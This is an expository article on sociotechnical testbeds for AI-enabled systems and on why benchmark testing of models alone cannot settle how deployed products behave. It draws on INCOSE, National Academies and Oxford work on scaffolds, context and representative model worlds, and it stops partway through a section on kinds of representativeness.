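# Sociotechnical testbeds for AI-enabled systems and the limits of testing models alone

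## AI-enabled systems, testbeds and trust

A sociotechnical testbed is a controlled setting in which researchers can run an AI system together with the people who use it and part of the organisation they work in. Interest in such testbeds comes mainly from systems engineering, the discipline of making the parts of a large technical project work together. The interest arises because most AI evaluation examines a model alone, whereas a working AI product also involves other software, users and their employer.

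An AI assistant in a medical clinic might summarise the patient's chart before a visit, check the doctor's diagnosis and write up the notes afterwards. The model produces the text, but whether the patient gets the right treatment also depends on which records the software passes to the model, whether the notes are a transcript or a summary, how the screen displays a doubtful suggestion, whether the doctor has time to read it, what the patient forgot to mention, and who in the clinic has the authority to act on the output.

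Zoe Szajnfarber, Tom McDermott and Valerie Sitterle analyze a clinic of this kind in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a special issue of INSIGHT, the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). They distinguish a single visit, which can be judged by how well it served the patient, from the whole clinic, which has to share doctors, tests and emergency slots among many patients. An AI assistant can change how the whole clinic runs as well as what happens in a visit. If nurses with AI support took over triage, for instance, doctors might be left with mostly difficult cases, quite possibly the ones on which the assistant is least reliable, even though the model itself had not changed.

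### The basic terms

An *AI-enabled system* is a system that depends materially on one or more AI components to work, along with its other parts and its users. The US Department of Defense uses the term in the title of its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A *sociotechnical system* is one whose results depend on how technology, people and organisations interact. Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* traces that term to the Tavistock Institute. After the Second World War, the institute's researchers found that new coal-mining machinery fell short of its expected gains because it broke up the small, stable teams around which miners had organised their work.

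A *model-level test* runs the AI model on fixed inputs and scores its outputs. It is usually a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. A *system-level test* runs the model together with its software, users and working conditions. For the clinic, a model-level test might give the model a thousand written case descriptions and count the correct diagnoses. A system-level test would have doctors use the finished product within ordinary appointment lengths and examine what they prescribed.

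Military testers made a similar distinction long before AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes two traditional phases. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification. Operational testing checks whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to those they expect in combat. An aircraft passed the first phase before moving to the second. The committee thinks this sequence fails for AI because a deployed model is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data, and its developers will retrain it as conditions change. Each retrained version needs testing again.

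A *testbed* is a controlled, instrumented setting for running a system, or a stand-in for it, under varied conditions and observing what happens. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, says that a benchmark dataset is enough for many algorithms, but interactive and multi-agent systems need an environment that responds to them. Instrumentation matters as much as responsiveness. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), which compares existing testbeds for mixed teams of people and software agents, gives its lowest rating for data collection to testbeds that record a few fixed data points, and its highest to those that let researchers define their own measures.

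The *unit under test* is everything whose behaviour the tester wants to judge. It is usually smaller than the testbed, which also has to supply the unit's surroundings. The result of a test can depend on what the unit includes. Suppose an AI assistant makes a sound suggestion, but the doctor misreads the screen and the patient gets the wrong drug. The tester would record a system failure if the unit includes the doctor, but a correct output and a human error if it doesn't.

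### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

*Trust* is an attitude, in this case the doctor's willingness to rely on the assistant. *Trustworthiness* consists of the system properties that justify this reliance. *Assurance* is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the system will behave acceptably in a stated use.

The National Academies recommend a set of definitions by David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation. Tate defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions: when employed correctly, it dependably does well what people intend it to do; when employed correctly, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things; and the people it is supposed to work with will dependably employ it correctly. The third condition makes users' conduct part of the system's trustworthiness. A benchmark score does not measure this condition because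 no user takes part in the test. A system is assured when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Testing should produce the evidence still missing from their argument.

Users may trust a system more or less than it warrants. In INCOSE's special issue, Sami Saliba and colleagues describe users who leave a capable system idle because they distrust it, and others who stop checking a poor system because they trust it too much. They cite a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which people in a simulated emergency evacuation followed an unreliable robot guide and ignored clearly marked exits.

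Doctors' trust in the assistant has to match its reliability case by case. Suppose that in 100 cases the assistant is wrong 10 times, a doctor working alone would be wrong 20 times, and both are wrong on the same 4. A doctor who accepts every suggestion makes 10 errors, one who ignores the assistant makes 20, and one who overrides it exactly when it is wrong makes 4. Telling doctors that the assistant is "90% accurate" may move them from 20 errors towards 10, but to get from 10 to 4 they also need some sign of *when* to doubt it. Testing the model alone gives its error rate but doesn't show how the clinic's doctors will use its suggestions.

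Saliba and colleagues report on a competition built around this problem. Six student teams had to guide simulated troops through mined terrain with the help of an AI mine detector and a human expert. The reliability of both varied with the conditions. Teams could not retrain the detection components they were given, so they could improve only how they combined and presented information, how their decision rules handled uncertainty, and which decisions they gave to the human. Seven judges scored the designs largely on their engineering methods, so the competition is better evidence of what engineers now consider part of trustworthiness than of which designs work.

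Evidence about the assistant can inform the clinic's choice of what to delegate to it, but someone at the clinic still has to make that choice. In a viewpoint article in the same issue, Jimmie McEver compares an AI system to a surgeon. Even if a surgeon has every credential, the hospital still decides which procedures the surgeon may perform alone and which need a second opinion.

### The 2024 proposal for a national testbed

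In 2024 the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university network attached to the US Department of Defense, and its partner, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, sent a proposal to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had asked for comments on topics including which testing methods suit AI systems. In *The need for a socio-technical systems testbed*, Szajnfarber and Verma replied that existing practice treats the model as if it were the system and stress-tests it across the conditions its developers anticipate. They argue that such testing has a limited ability to catch emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that nobody could infer from its parts. They attribute this behaviour to the randomness of AI algorithms and the interactions of many actors and systems over time.

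Randomness on its own is a weak reason to build a new kind of facility. A tester can put the same question to a model a thousand times and report the spread of answers. Interaction over time is the stronger ground, because the inputs in later rounds depend on what people did with the outputs in earlier ones, and a fixed list of questions has no later rounds. (The formal version of the argument against inferring from the model alone needs more room than a four-page letter gives it.)

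Szajnfarber and Verma want a testbed that would serve as a national resource. It would help to develop general safety guidelines for whole classes of AI-enabled systems. It would also act as a "test range", modeled on a military proving ground, where federal agencies could evaluate a system before buying or deploying it and train the people who will operate it. An earlier proposal, Huang's (2022) *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, also called for a federal testbed, but for the AI *models* that the government procures to provide services to citizens, rather than for AI-enabled systems.

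They ask for three kinds of work:

- A community of practice, since agencies, companies and universities face similar problems and might share testbeds. Members could also compare methods that rarely meet, such as war games and simulations with real hardware in the loop.
- Basic research on what makes a testbed representative, including how much of the users' environment it must reproduce and which aspects of size matter.
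- Prototype testbeds for several systems that differ in kind: some in which information flows, as on social media, some with physical flows, such as drone swarms, and some that centre on operations, such as delivering goods.

The second item includes the question on which the rest depends, namely how much of the real system a testbed must replicate before its results hold outside it. Szajnfarber and Verma (2024) leave this open. They argue that the answer varies with the purpose of the evaluation, that a drastic simplification may sometimes be acceptable, and that earthquake engineering and biology already have working rules of this sort. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) had already listed among its research directions how to determine whether a testbed captures a given characteristic of the real environment, and whether the differences would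 undermine systems developed on it.

The proposal is also a bid for the work, and nearly half of it explains why SERC and its partner are "particularly well positioned" to carry out all three activities. It cites a network of 25 universities, more than $35 million of research spending in the previous academic fiscal year, and a contract under which the government can commission them without competition. The diagnosis may still be right, but the letter reports no experiment to support it, so readers would need to look elsewhere for evidence. The letter describes even its own example of an existing prototype, a "test harness" that Virginia Tech is leading for the Department of Defense, as concentrating on the model pipeline. Other efforts were still looking at the extension to physical systems with users in the loop.

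### From the model to the system in use

In INCOSE's special issue, Tyler Cody and Peter Beling describe how the scope of testing grew over the decade. In 2020 the task was to accept that a machine-learning model could be a working function of a system and that it did not behave like ordinary software. Its behaviour depended on data and training, and its failures were probabilistic, whereas those of conventional code were deterministic. Testers therefore examined the model, its data and the range of conditions in which it operated. In 2022 a workshop in a series that SERC runs with the US Army adopted the formula that AI *is* a system, and its report called for testing in the context of the larger system. By 2023 the workshop's themes included continuous testing and testbeds for human-AI teams. By 2025, in Cody and Beling's account, testing covered the AI-enabled system as a sociotechnical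 system, including its users, its organisation and its changes over time.

Cody and Beling forecast that by 2030 AI will also write many of the requirements, the code and the tests, so testers will have to examine the process that generates a system as well as the system itself. Their account of earlier years relies mainly on SERC's own workshop reports, so it shows what one community thought but does not establish that testing in the field kept pace. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it did. The report's key points, which the organisers say Google's Gemini partly generated, describe trustworthiness as a property of systems and identify an opportunity for public-private testbeds that mix real people and equipment with simulated ones. Yet at the same workshop, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI described internal testbeds meant to help the armed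 services create and run benchmarks for their own domains, which is narrower than testing whole systems with the people who use them.

Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle say the wider unit should include human-human, human-AI and AI-AI interactions "at relevant scale". In the clinic, these would be a nurse handing a patient over to a doctor, the doctor reading the assistant's summary, and a scheduling program acting on the output of a triage program. They reason that AI now automates some of the thinking and deciding in a system, and that systems with complex operator involvement often produce surprises when their parts are combined. Testing is therefore partly a means of discovery, as it was for the Mars rovers, and a tester cannot list every failure to look for in advance.

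They apply this argument more strongly to some systems than to others. A drone whose AI components no longer change after delivery might go through acceptance testing much as a traditional system would, because physics tends to damp erratic behaviour and only professionals operate it. A generative AI tool lacks both protections, since people with widely different experience use it directly and nothing physical damps its behaviour. The clinic's assistant falls somewhere between the two, because its users are professionals but physics does very little to limit its behaviour.

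### Scale, scope and interfaces

When the unit under test includes people and organisations, no testbed can contain all of it, so the designer has to decide what to scale down, what to leave out and how to connect the rest.

*Scale* is how many users, agents and cases a testbed contains, and how much time it covers, compared with the real system. Szajnfarber and Verma use the example of social media, asking how large a network of users must be to reproduce the dynamics of a platform with billions of them. A modest network might be enough if the important behaviour occurs within small clusters of acquaintances. If that behaviour depends on rare links between clusters, a small network may contain none of them, and the behaviour would not appear.

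*Scope* describes which parts of the real system a testbed includes, simulates or leaves out. A testbed that consists of one consulting room can show whether the assistant shortens the writing of notes, but not whether the clinic treats more patients as a result, because that may depend on the laboratory, the appointment book and the nurses, which are all outside the room. Adding more doctors and consulting rooms would increase the testbed's scale without bringing any of these missing parts into its scope.

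An *interface* is a point where parts exchange information, decisions or force, including the boundary between the real and simulated parts of a testbed. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) give the example of car software that detects a drift out of the lane and either warns the driver or steers the car back. The detector could be the same in both cases, but what passes between it and the driver is different. They also simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield and found that changing only how the human was involved altered the results significantly, while technical performance stayed constant. The simulated human was a set of programmed rules, so the finding shows that an interface can matter a great deal but provides little evidence about the size of the effect with real operators.

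Choices about scale and interfaces also affect each other. When Singh and Szajnfarber enlarged the map but kept the density of mines the same, the relative performance of some human-AI arrangements changed considerably. A tester who compared them only on the small map might have recommended the wrong one.

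## Theory and benchmark audits: what a test of the model alone can show

In the minefield simulations, changing how a person worked with an AI component altered the results while the component stayed the same. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues at Oxford, 2026) generalizes from observations like this. Its subject is *alignment*, meaning how far an AI system does what the people concerned want of it. Alignment benchmarks score a model's answers to fixed questions, and people then cite the scores as evidence about products built on the model. The paper argues that this inference is invalid, and supports the claim with a short logical argument, an audit of sixteen benchmarks and a small experiment.

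### Why the model does not settle the system's behaviour

They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

*B = f(M, S, C)*

*M* is the model, with its trained weights. *S* is the *scaffold*, meaning the prompts, memory, retrieval, tools and screens that a product places around the model. *C* is the context, meaning who uses the system, for what tasks and under whose oversight. A benchmark changes the model and keeps everything else the same, so it shows how *B* varies with *M* at one setting of *S* and *C*. We can't work out *B* for a particular product from the benchmark unless the product has the same *S* and *C* or the differences don't affect *B*.

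Their example is two clinical products built on the same model. One passes the user's question, such as one about a drug interaction, straight to the model and returns its first answer. The other makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. Any test of the model alone gives the same result for both products because they use the same model.

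Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable from some data only if different values of the quantity would produce different data. Suppose a formula *g* could turn the results of a model test, *T(M)*, into deployed behaviour, so that *B = g(T(M))*. The two clinical products share *M* and therefore *T(M)*, so *g* would give the same behaviour for both. They behave differently, so no such formula exists. Adding questions to the benchmark doesn't help, because both products would still have the same test results, however long and detailed the test.

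The argument is sound but shows something fairly narrow: no formula can give exact behaviour from the model test alone. The model test could still be a good guide. If every plausible scaffold moved the results by a point or two, a benchmark would predict *B* well enough for most purposes. The two clinical products are also hypothetical. How much a tester loses by ignoring *S* and *C* depends on how strongly they affect *B*, and especially on whether their effects differ between models.

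To see why that last condition matters, suppose a clinic tests two models, X and Y, on 100 medication questions. It runs each model once with a plain prompt and once with a scaffold that makes the model ask for missing facts, then counts the safe answers.

| Safe answers out of 100 (invented figures) | Plain prompt | Clarification scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 84 |
| Model Y | 70 | 92 |

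Model X wins by 10 with the plain prompt and loses by 8 with the scaffold. If the clinic picks the model with the higher single score, however that score is calculated, it will choose the wrong model for one of the two products. This will be the product with the scaffold if X scores higher, and the plain product if Y does. Averaging the columns gives 82 for X and 81 for Y, which suggests that the choice hardly matters, but in either product the models differ by at least 8 answers in a hundred.

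If the scaffold had added 4 safe answers to both models, a single score would have ranked them correctly everywhere. The single score fails because the size of the scaffold's effect depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Two scores per model would solve the clinic's problem, but the second score comes from running the model inside the scaffold, which is already a step towards a system-level test. Testing three models with four scaffolds in five kinds of clinic would also mean covering 60 combinations.

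### What sixteen benchmarks measure

If some properties depend this much on scaffold and context, we might at least expect benchmarks to score them. Vishwarupe and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and a control, JudgeBench, which tests AI models that grade other models' answers. They then added five more benchmarks to meet the objection that the sample was small. Two outside coders read the papers and documentation behind each benchmark and scored it on eight dimensions, with 0 for absent, 1 for partial or incidental and 2 for explicitly measured. Nobody ran any models for this part. The totals below are sums of the published scores.

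| Property | Benchmarks that explicitly measure it, out of 16 | Benchmarks with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of an incomplete request | 1 | 5 |
| User's control over how the model reaches an answer | 0 | 1 |
| Help for the user in checking the answer | 0 | 0 |
| Memory of earlier turns in a conversation | 4 | 3 |
| Building a shared understanding with the user | 2 | 4 |
| Who does the work of correcting misunderstandings | 1 | 1 |
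| Adaptation to the particular user | 1 | 1 |
| Realistic workflow, policy and oversight | 1 | 10 |

They stress the finding in the third row. None of the sixteen assesses whether an answer helps the user check it, for instance by stating its assumptions, giving its confidence or citing a source. Several have elaborate methods for checking answers, but these are for the graders. The clinic's doctors need help checking the assistant's answers so that they know when to doubt them.

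Four benchmarks do examine interaction seriously, each covering a different part of it. CURATe tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about a user through a long conversation. Rifts tests whether it asks for clarification or follows up at the right moment. τ-bench tests agents that use tools under a company's policies, and Common Ground uses a collaborative puzzle to examine how the partners notice and repair misunderstandings. A developer who wanted to know how a model behaves in a working conversation would have to run all four and would still have no figure for the third row.

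Realistic data did not guarantee a realistic test. Chatbot Arena, where the public chats with models and says which answer they prefer, earned partial credit on four dimensions. Arena-Hard, which uses a filtered set of Chatbot Arena's questions, kept that credit on only one of the four. WildBench takes 1,024 tasks from more than a million real conversations but grades one response per task against a checklist, so the score does not reflect most of the conversation.

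The coders agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. To allow for luck, the paper reports Cohen's kappa, which is

*κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)*

where *p_o* is the observed share of agreement and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction matters here because nearly three-quarters of the final scores are zeros, so two coders who scattered scores at random in those proportions would already agree more than half the time. Kappa came out at 0.87 overall, though at only 0.58 in the main audit for the handling of incomplete requests.

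A high kappa means that two trained people can apply the rubric in the same way, not that the rubric covers the right questions. Three of its eight dimensions come from the group's own earlier work, and the group concedes that a rubric drawn from another tradition, such as research on how models exploit badly specified goals, would have produced a different audit.

The way disagreements were settled also biases the audit's result slightly. Doubtful cases got the lower score, which the audit calls conservative, but lower scores favor the audit's argument that benchmarks measure little. Seven of the eight disagreements ended with the lower score. One of them affected the row of zeros. One coder gave partial credit to HELM, a broad suite of tests, for its explanation metrics, and the other objected that those metrics serve researchers. Had the credit stood, the finding would still have held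 in the form "no benchmark explicitly measures it". The scoring in the last row was, if anything, generous, since at least four of the ten partial scores were given because real users wrote the questions, and that doesn't amount to testing a workflow.

The audit and the formula are about different gaps. Benchmark makers could start scoring help with checking now, and Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that some should, but the new score would still hold only for the scaffold used in the test.

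### One instruction, three models

The experiment tests whether that restriction matters in practice. The group put each of 15 questions on medical, legal and technical subjects to three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout) under each of four system prompts, the standing instructions that a product gives a model before the user's first message. This produced 60 transcripts per model and 180 in all.

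The first of four instructions set up a plain chatbot. The second told the model to ask for missing details before answering, and the third told it to propose a plan and wait for approval. The fourth told it to make its answer easier to check by stating its confidence, its assumptions and some ways to verify the answer. The paper illustrates them with a user who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that makes the body retain potassium, and asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. Under the fourth instruction, the model states its assumption that the user has healthy kidneys and suggests a blood test.

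Two coders who could not see the instructions scored the transcripts from 0 to 2. Below are the average scores for help with checking on the 12 questions that left out something important.

| Model | Plain chatbot | Ask first | Plan first | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

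When instructed to support checking, Claude scored at the top of the scale on all 12 questions, but GPT-4o's score did not change. The paper calls GPT-4o "saturated", which is odd because it scored near the bottom of the scale. Llama scored highest with no special instruction, although the differences among its scores could be due to chance (*p* = 0.063).

The table also contains a real reversal like the one in the invented example. Llama scores higher than Claude as a plain chatbot (1.25 to 0.42) but lower under the instruction to support checking (0.50 to 2.00). Even if the twelve scores behind each average were as spread out as that average allows, the smaller of these two gaps would still exceed two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Searching a table for reversals will sometimes turn one up by chance, so this result needs repeating with new questions.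 If the reversal holds, no single score for "helps users to check answers" can rank these two models for both products.

The results for asking questions were weaker. Telling the model to ask for missing details raised Claude's average for handling incomplete requests from 0.25 to 0.67 and GPT-4o's from 0.83 to 1.00, but Llama's stayed at 0.33. In the clinical example, a product that reliably holds back its recommendation until it has the patient's history would probably need software to enforce that step, because an instruction alone often failed to make the models ask.

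Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge most of the experiment's limits. They varied only the system prompt, leaving out memory, retrieval, tools and screens, and coded three of their eight dimensions. They chose four scaffolds as a minimal proof of principle, and each average covers only 12 questions, so the effect sizes are rough. No users took part, so the scores measure whether a text contains assumptions and suggested checks. Experiments with real users would be needed to show whether anyone makes better decisions as a result.

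Two further weaknesses affect what the result means. The coders never saw the system prompts, but they could infer the prompt from an answer that ended with a confidence level and a list of checks, so the blinding was weak. More seriously, the rubric rewards almost exactly what the last instruction requires, so the experiment largely measures which models follow the system prompt. IFEval, one of the sixteen benchmarks in the audit, already tests instruction-following. A good enough benchmark of that kind might predict which models a scaffold will change, but the experiment did not test this.

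The paper's own illustration shows how easily one transcript can mislead. It presents GPT-4o answering the potassium question with a full set of assumptions and checks, and it awards the maximum of 2. In the blinded test, GPT-4o's average of 0.33 means that at most two answers in twelve can have reached that level. (The caption says that the conversation is illustrative.)

Though small, this experiment gives decent evidence that a scaffold's effect can depend on the model, and when it does, a single score is not enough. It doesn't show how common or how large such effects are in products that people use. GPT-4o had the same result in all four columns, so its plain-chatbot result would have predicted the other three perfectly, but a tester could learn that only by running them.

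The Oxford group left one part of the formula, context, unchanged. In INCOSE's special issue, Singh and Szajnfarber vary it in a newer version of their minefield simulation, with 21 ways of dividing the work between a human and the same AI classifier. They set the classifier's accuracy at 80 to 85% on sand and 55 to 75% in woodland. When they replaced a map of mixed terrain with one that was all sand, crossing times changed by significantly different amounts in 161 of the 210 possible pairs of arrangements. An arrangement that was best on one terrain could lose its lead on another. The simulated humans are again programmed rules, so the earlier caution about the size of the effect still applies.

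### Behaviour that develops over time

So far *B* has had one value for each combination of model, scaffold and context, and a patient tester could in principle fill in the whole table. A second line of argument reaches the same conclusion from a different direction. It holds that the table will not stay still, because what the system does today changes the context in which it works tomorrow. With a subscript for time, the formula becomes

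*B_t = f(M, S, C_t)* and *C_{t+1} = h(C_t, B_t)*

Here *h* describes how users and organisations respond. Behaviour can drift even though the model and the scaffold never change.

In another invented example, the clinic's assistant is wrong in 10 out of 100 cases. At first the doctors review 80 of its suggestions and catch every error in them, so 2 errors reach patients. After some months of mostly good suggestions, they review only 40, and the number of errors that reach patients triples to 6. The assistant's accuracy on a benchmark would have stayed at 90% throughout.

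*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists several ways this can happen. The data that reach a system change, users adapt to its outputs, people find uses that the developer never intended, and feedback between users and system can amplify a bias. According to *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), such loops are hard to capture with methods that track only inputs and outputs. Vadlamani and colleagues' paper is a position paper that relies on other researchers' studies for these effects, so it is better evidence that they occur than of how often they do.

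Time matters for groups of machines as well. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that agents which are harmless one by one can form a dangerous whole. His examples come from the theory of distributed computing and include deadlock, where every part waits for another. Picture two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor, each with a rule to wait until the other has passed. Each robot is perfectly safe when tested alone, and together they stand there for good. (Researchers have reported a less mechanical case, in which groups of AI agents develop biases that no single agent shows.)

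This second argument doesn't show that only a test of the whole can reveal the problem. An engineer who reads the robots' two rules side by side can predict the deadlock without building a corridor. In conventional engineering, exact descriptions of the parts and how they connect are often enough to deduce what the whole will do. But with a learned component or a busy doctor, nobody has an exact description to reason from, so engineers have to observe what the whole does instead.

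### The case for testing models

Testing models alone is still useful, and there is a good case for doing most testing at that level. A benchmark is easy to repeat, so developers can run it after every round of retraining and catch new defects before users encounter them. It also gives laboratories a common measure. Vadlamani and colleagues, who want much more auditing of deployed systems, credit benchmarks with enabling the field's rapid progress and finding certain classes of failure before release.

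Comparability is the strongest of these points. If every deployment is unique, results from one clinic are little help in predicting results at the next, and researchers who can't compare results can't learn which models are better. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept the problem and propose that researchers agree on a few standard scaffolds and test every model inside them. That would help, but it would not give buyers a single ranking, because in the paper's own table, whether Llama or Claude ranks higher depends on the scaffold.

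Testing the model alone also helps with diagnosis. When a clinic gets poor results, a test of the whole clinic may show only that something is wrong. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) warns that evaluators who neglect context can mistake the effects of workflow, incentives or human-system interaction for the performance of the model. It recommends specifying the context, but the risk of this mistake is equally a reason to keep testing the model separately. If the model's score on fixed questions has not changed since last year but the clinic's error rate has doubled, the staff can start with the screens and the workload.

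Another objection is that researchers need not worry about the gap because companies already measure their deployed systems through usage data and controlled comparisons between versions. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that clicks, speed and completed tasks reflect the operator's goals and may miss whether users can check what they are told. This seems right, but it criticizes only the companies' choice of measures. Usage data still come from the real *S* and *C*, unlike the results of any benchmark.

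### Frozen components and generative tools

The systems engineers have a more specific defence. Szajnfarber, McDermott and Sitterle report in INCOSE's special issue that many of their colleagues find the alarm about AI overblown or misdirected, since aerospace and defence systems have used non-deterministic algorithms to make decisions for decades. The three support this defence only for acceptance testing, where they think a drone with frozen AI components might be treated much like a traditional system. They consider generative tools the harder case, and think even the drone may differ from traditional systems during design and after deployment.

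The formula explains why this could work for a drone. Freezing the parameters fixes *M*. The airframe, sensors and control software fix most of *S*, while trained operators and a defined mission keep *C* within bounds. An acceptance test then runs the system with nearly the same combination of *M*, *S* and *C* as it will have in flight, which is the condition under which Vishwarupe and colleagues allow the inference. The case is therefore consistent with their argument. It does not vindicate the benchmark, because the acceptance test covers the whole drone, and the image classifier is only one part of it.

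The permission also no longer holds when the context changes. The three engineers say that frozen components can perform very well yet be fragile in surroundings that differ from those they were built for. In the student minefield competition, the organisers gave teams detectors trained under conditions only partly like those of the mission. The placeholder accuracies they supplied for the first phase ranged from 56% to 96% across a single map. A certificate stating the detector's average accuracy would have been correct but of little use to a vehicle in a square where accuracy was low.

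The two cases probably differ more in *S* and *C* than in whether the model is frozen, since a chatbot's weights are usually just as fixed between releases as those of a drone's classifier. A company can rewrite a chatbot's system prompt or connect it to new tools overnight, and anyone may use it to ask about anything. *S* and *C* then vary too widely for any acceptance test to sample well. A clinic can bring its assistant somewhat closer to the drone's case by fixing the version and the prompts, limiting the tasks and training the staff, but it would have to test again whenever it relaxed one of these.

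### Which inferences fail

A score of 90% on a benchmark supports the claim that the model gets about 90% of such questions right in that setting. To conclude that a product built on the model will be right 90% of the time, we must also assume that the product has the same scaffold, the same mix of cases, and users who pass the answers on unaltered. If model X beats model Y on the benchmark, concluding that a product built on X will be better than one built on Y requires only the weaker assumption that the scaffold does not change their order. A large lead on the benchmark makes that assumption more plausible, but a lead of a point or two gives it little support.

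Ruling a model out on a test of the model alone is often safer than ruling it in. A clinic needs no testbed to reject a model that cannot read a prescription. But Vishwarupe and colleagues go too far when they say that evidence from a lower level sets an upper bound on what the deployed system will do. Their own experiment contradicts this, because Claude scored 0.42 for help with checking as a plain chatbot and 2.00 with one added instruction. A clinic that rejected Claude on the first score would have rejected the best performer in the study. A bad score rules a model out only when no scaffold the clinic would use can supply what is missing or catch the error.

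The same goes for single defects. If a tester finds a question to which the model answers with a lethal dose, that disproves the claim that the model never does this. It disproves the same claim about the product only if the question can reach the model in the product and the answer can get past any filters and the doctor.

Sifakis writes that testing can reveal defects in a neural network but cannot prove that there are none. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that conventional software has no defects, and when they test it, they can at least check that every line or branch of the program has run. Sifakis knows of no equivalent measure of coverage for a neural network. When a system works in language, someone must also interpret its answer before anyone can call it right.

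He also argues against the shortcut of testing a system on the hardest cases and assuming it will handle the easy ones. Experiments with simulated traffic showed that an AI-driven vehicle that copes with a complicated junction may fail at a simpler one. If the same is true of medical models, a high score on difficult diagnoses would not guarantee accuracy on routine ones, even with the scaffold and context held constant.

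The amount of testing needed is also prohibitive. According to Sifakis, safety-critical tasks require a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate, a tester would need about 300 million hours of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that, which would take one machine about 34,000 years.

These last limits also apply to tests of whole systems. Like a benchmark, a testbed with doctors and nurses can't prove the absence of defects, and it runs far fewer cases for the same money. Its advantage is that it runs them with something close to the real scaffold and the real users, but this is worth the expense only to the extent that the testbed resembles the clinic in the ways that matter.

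## Representativeness: when a small test can stand for a large system

A testbed can't resemble the clinic in every way, so its designer has to decide which resemblances matter. Researchers who study engineering teams faced the same problem before AI testers did. A spacecraft project can occupy thousands of people for years, and nobody can rerun one with a single thing changed, so these researchers often study students, training exercises or games instead. They then have to justify applying their findings to spacecraft projects.

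### Model worlds

Szajnfarber, Grogan and colleagues, in *A Call for Consensus on the Use of Representative Model Worlds* (2020), call these substitute settings *model worlds*. A model world is an abstraction of the real world in which subjects perform tasks in a context, and researchers make or adopt one to answer a research question. The *subject* may be a person, a group or a thing. The *task* is what the subject does, and the *context* is anything around the subject that affects how it performs the task, such as tools, colleagues and incentives. For the clinic, the subject might be a doctor working with the AI assistant, the task a diagnosis, and the context a fifteen-minute appointment with incomplete records. The subject can also be a wing, whose task is to produce lift in a stream of air. At least one of the three elements has to differ from reality, so an observer who follows a design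 team through its normal work is studying the real world, not a model world.

Researchers *adopt* a model world when they use a suitable simplification that other people built for their own purposes. For example, NASA runs hundreds of short studies a year in which experts work out a spacecraft concept together in one room, and researchers have observed some of these studies. Others have used training simulations for humanitarian relief, and some have used drama troupes, reasoning that putting on a play has something in common with systems engineering.

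Researchers *construct* a model world when they build the setting themselves, which lets them choose what to simplify. Grogan and de Weck, for instance, made tabletop games about satellite networks, using cards and chips in place of hardware. The games represented space and time crudely, but the players talked enough for researchers to study strategy. A computer version would represent space and time more realistically, but much of the conversation would be lost.

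*Representativeness* is the degree to which conclusions drawn in a model world hold in the real one, and it is meaningful only for a stated question. The tabletop version of the satellite game suits questions about how partners bargain, while the computer version suits questions about when satellites can exchange data, so neither is more representative in general. Similarly, Szajnfarber and colleagues think NASA's studies may represent the rules of thumb that experts use in design but not how they communicate, because the studies put everyone in one room for a week.

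Aircraft designers know when one of their simplified models can stand for a real wing. They often calculate lift and drag from the wing's *aerofoil*, the two-dimensional shape of its cross-section. This treats the wing as infinitely long, so it has no tips. On a real wing, air leaks around the tips from the high pressure below to the low pressure above, which reduces the lift. The leak matters little on long, narrow wings, so the two-dimensional model works for them, but it matters a great deal on short, broad wings, which need a three-dimensional model of realistic length.

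A textbook approximation shows that the failure is gradual. If a thin wing of ideal outline is *A* times as long as its average width, then

*lift of the real wing = lift from the two-dimensional model × A / (A + 2)*

With *A* = 20, the real wing has 91% of the calculated lift, so the model overstates the lift by 10%. With *A* = 4, the real wing has 67%, and the model overstates the lift by 50%. Even the larger error may not matter to a designer who only wants to know which of two thin profiles lifts more at a given angle, because the same factor applies to both.

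Szajnfarber and colleagues point out that this model took many years of research to develop, and that it is useful only because engineers know where it stops working. They want the same kind of knowledge about model worlds with people in them, and say that their field has no shared standards for it.

### Three kinds of representativeness

They attribute part of the confusion to "representative" meaning different things in different disciplines. They separate three meanings with an example. A researcher wants to know whether engineers who need a figure from another discipline call a colleague or look it up in a shared database, and why.

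*Statistical representativeness* concerns whether results from a sample hold for the population it came from. The researcher surveys engineers at one large company. If she sends the survey to all of them or to a random subset, and whether they reply is unrelated to how they look things up, the results hold for all the company's engineers. They don't directly support any claim about engineers elsewhere.

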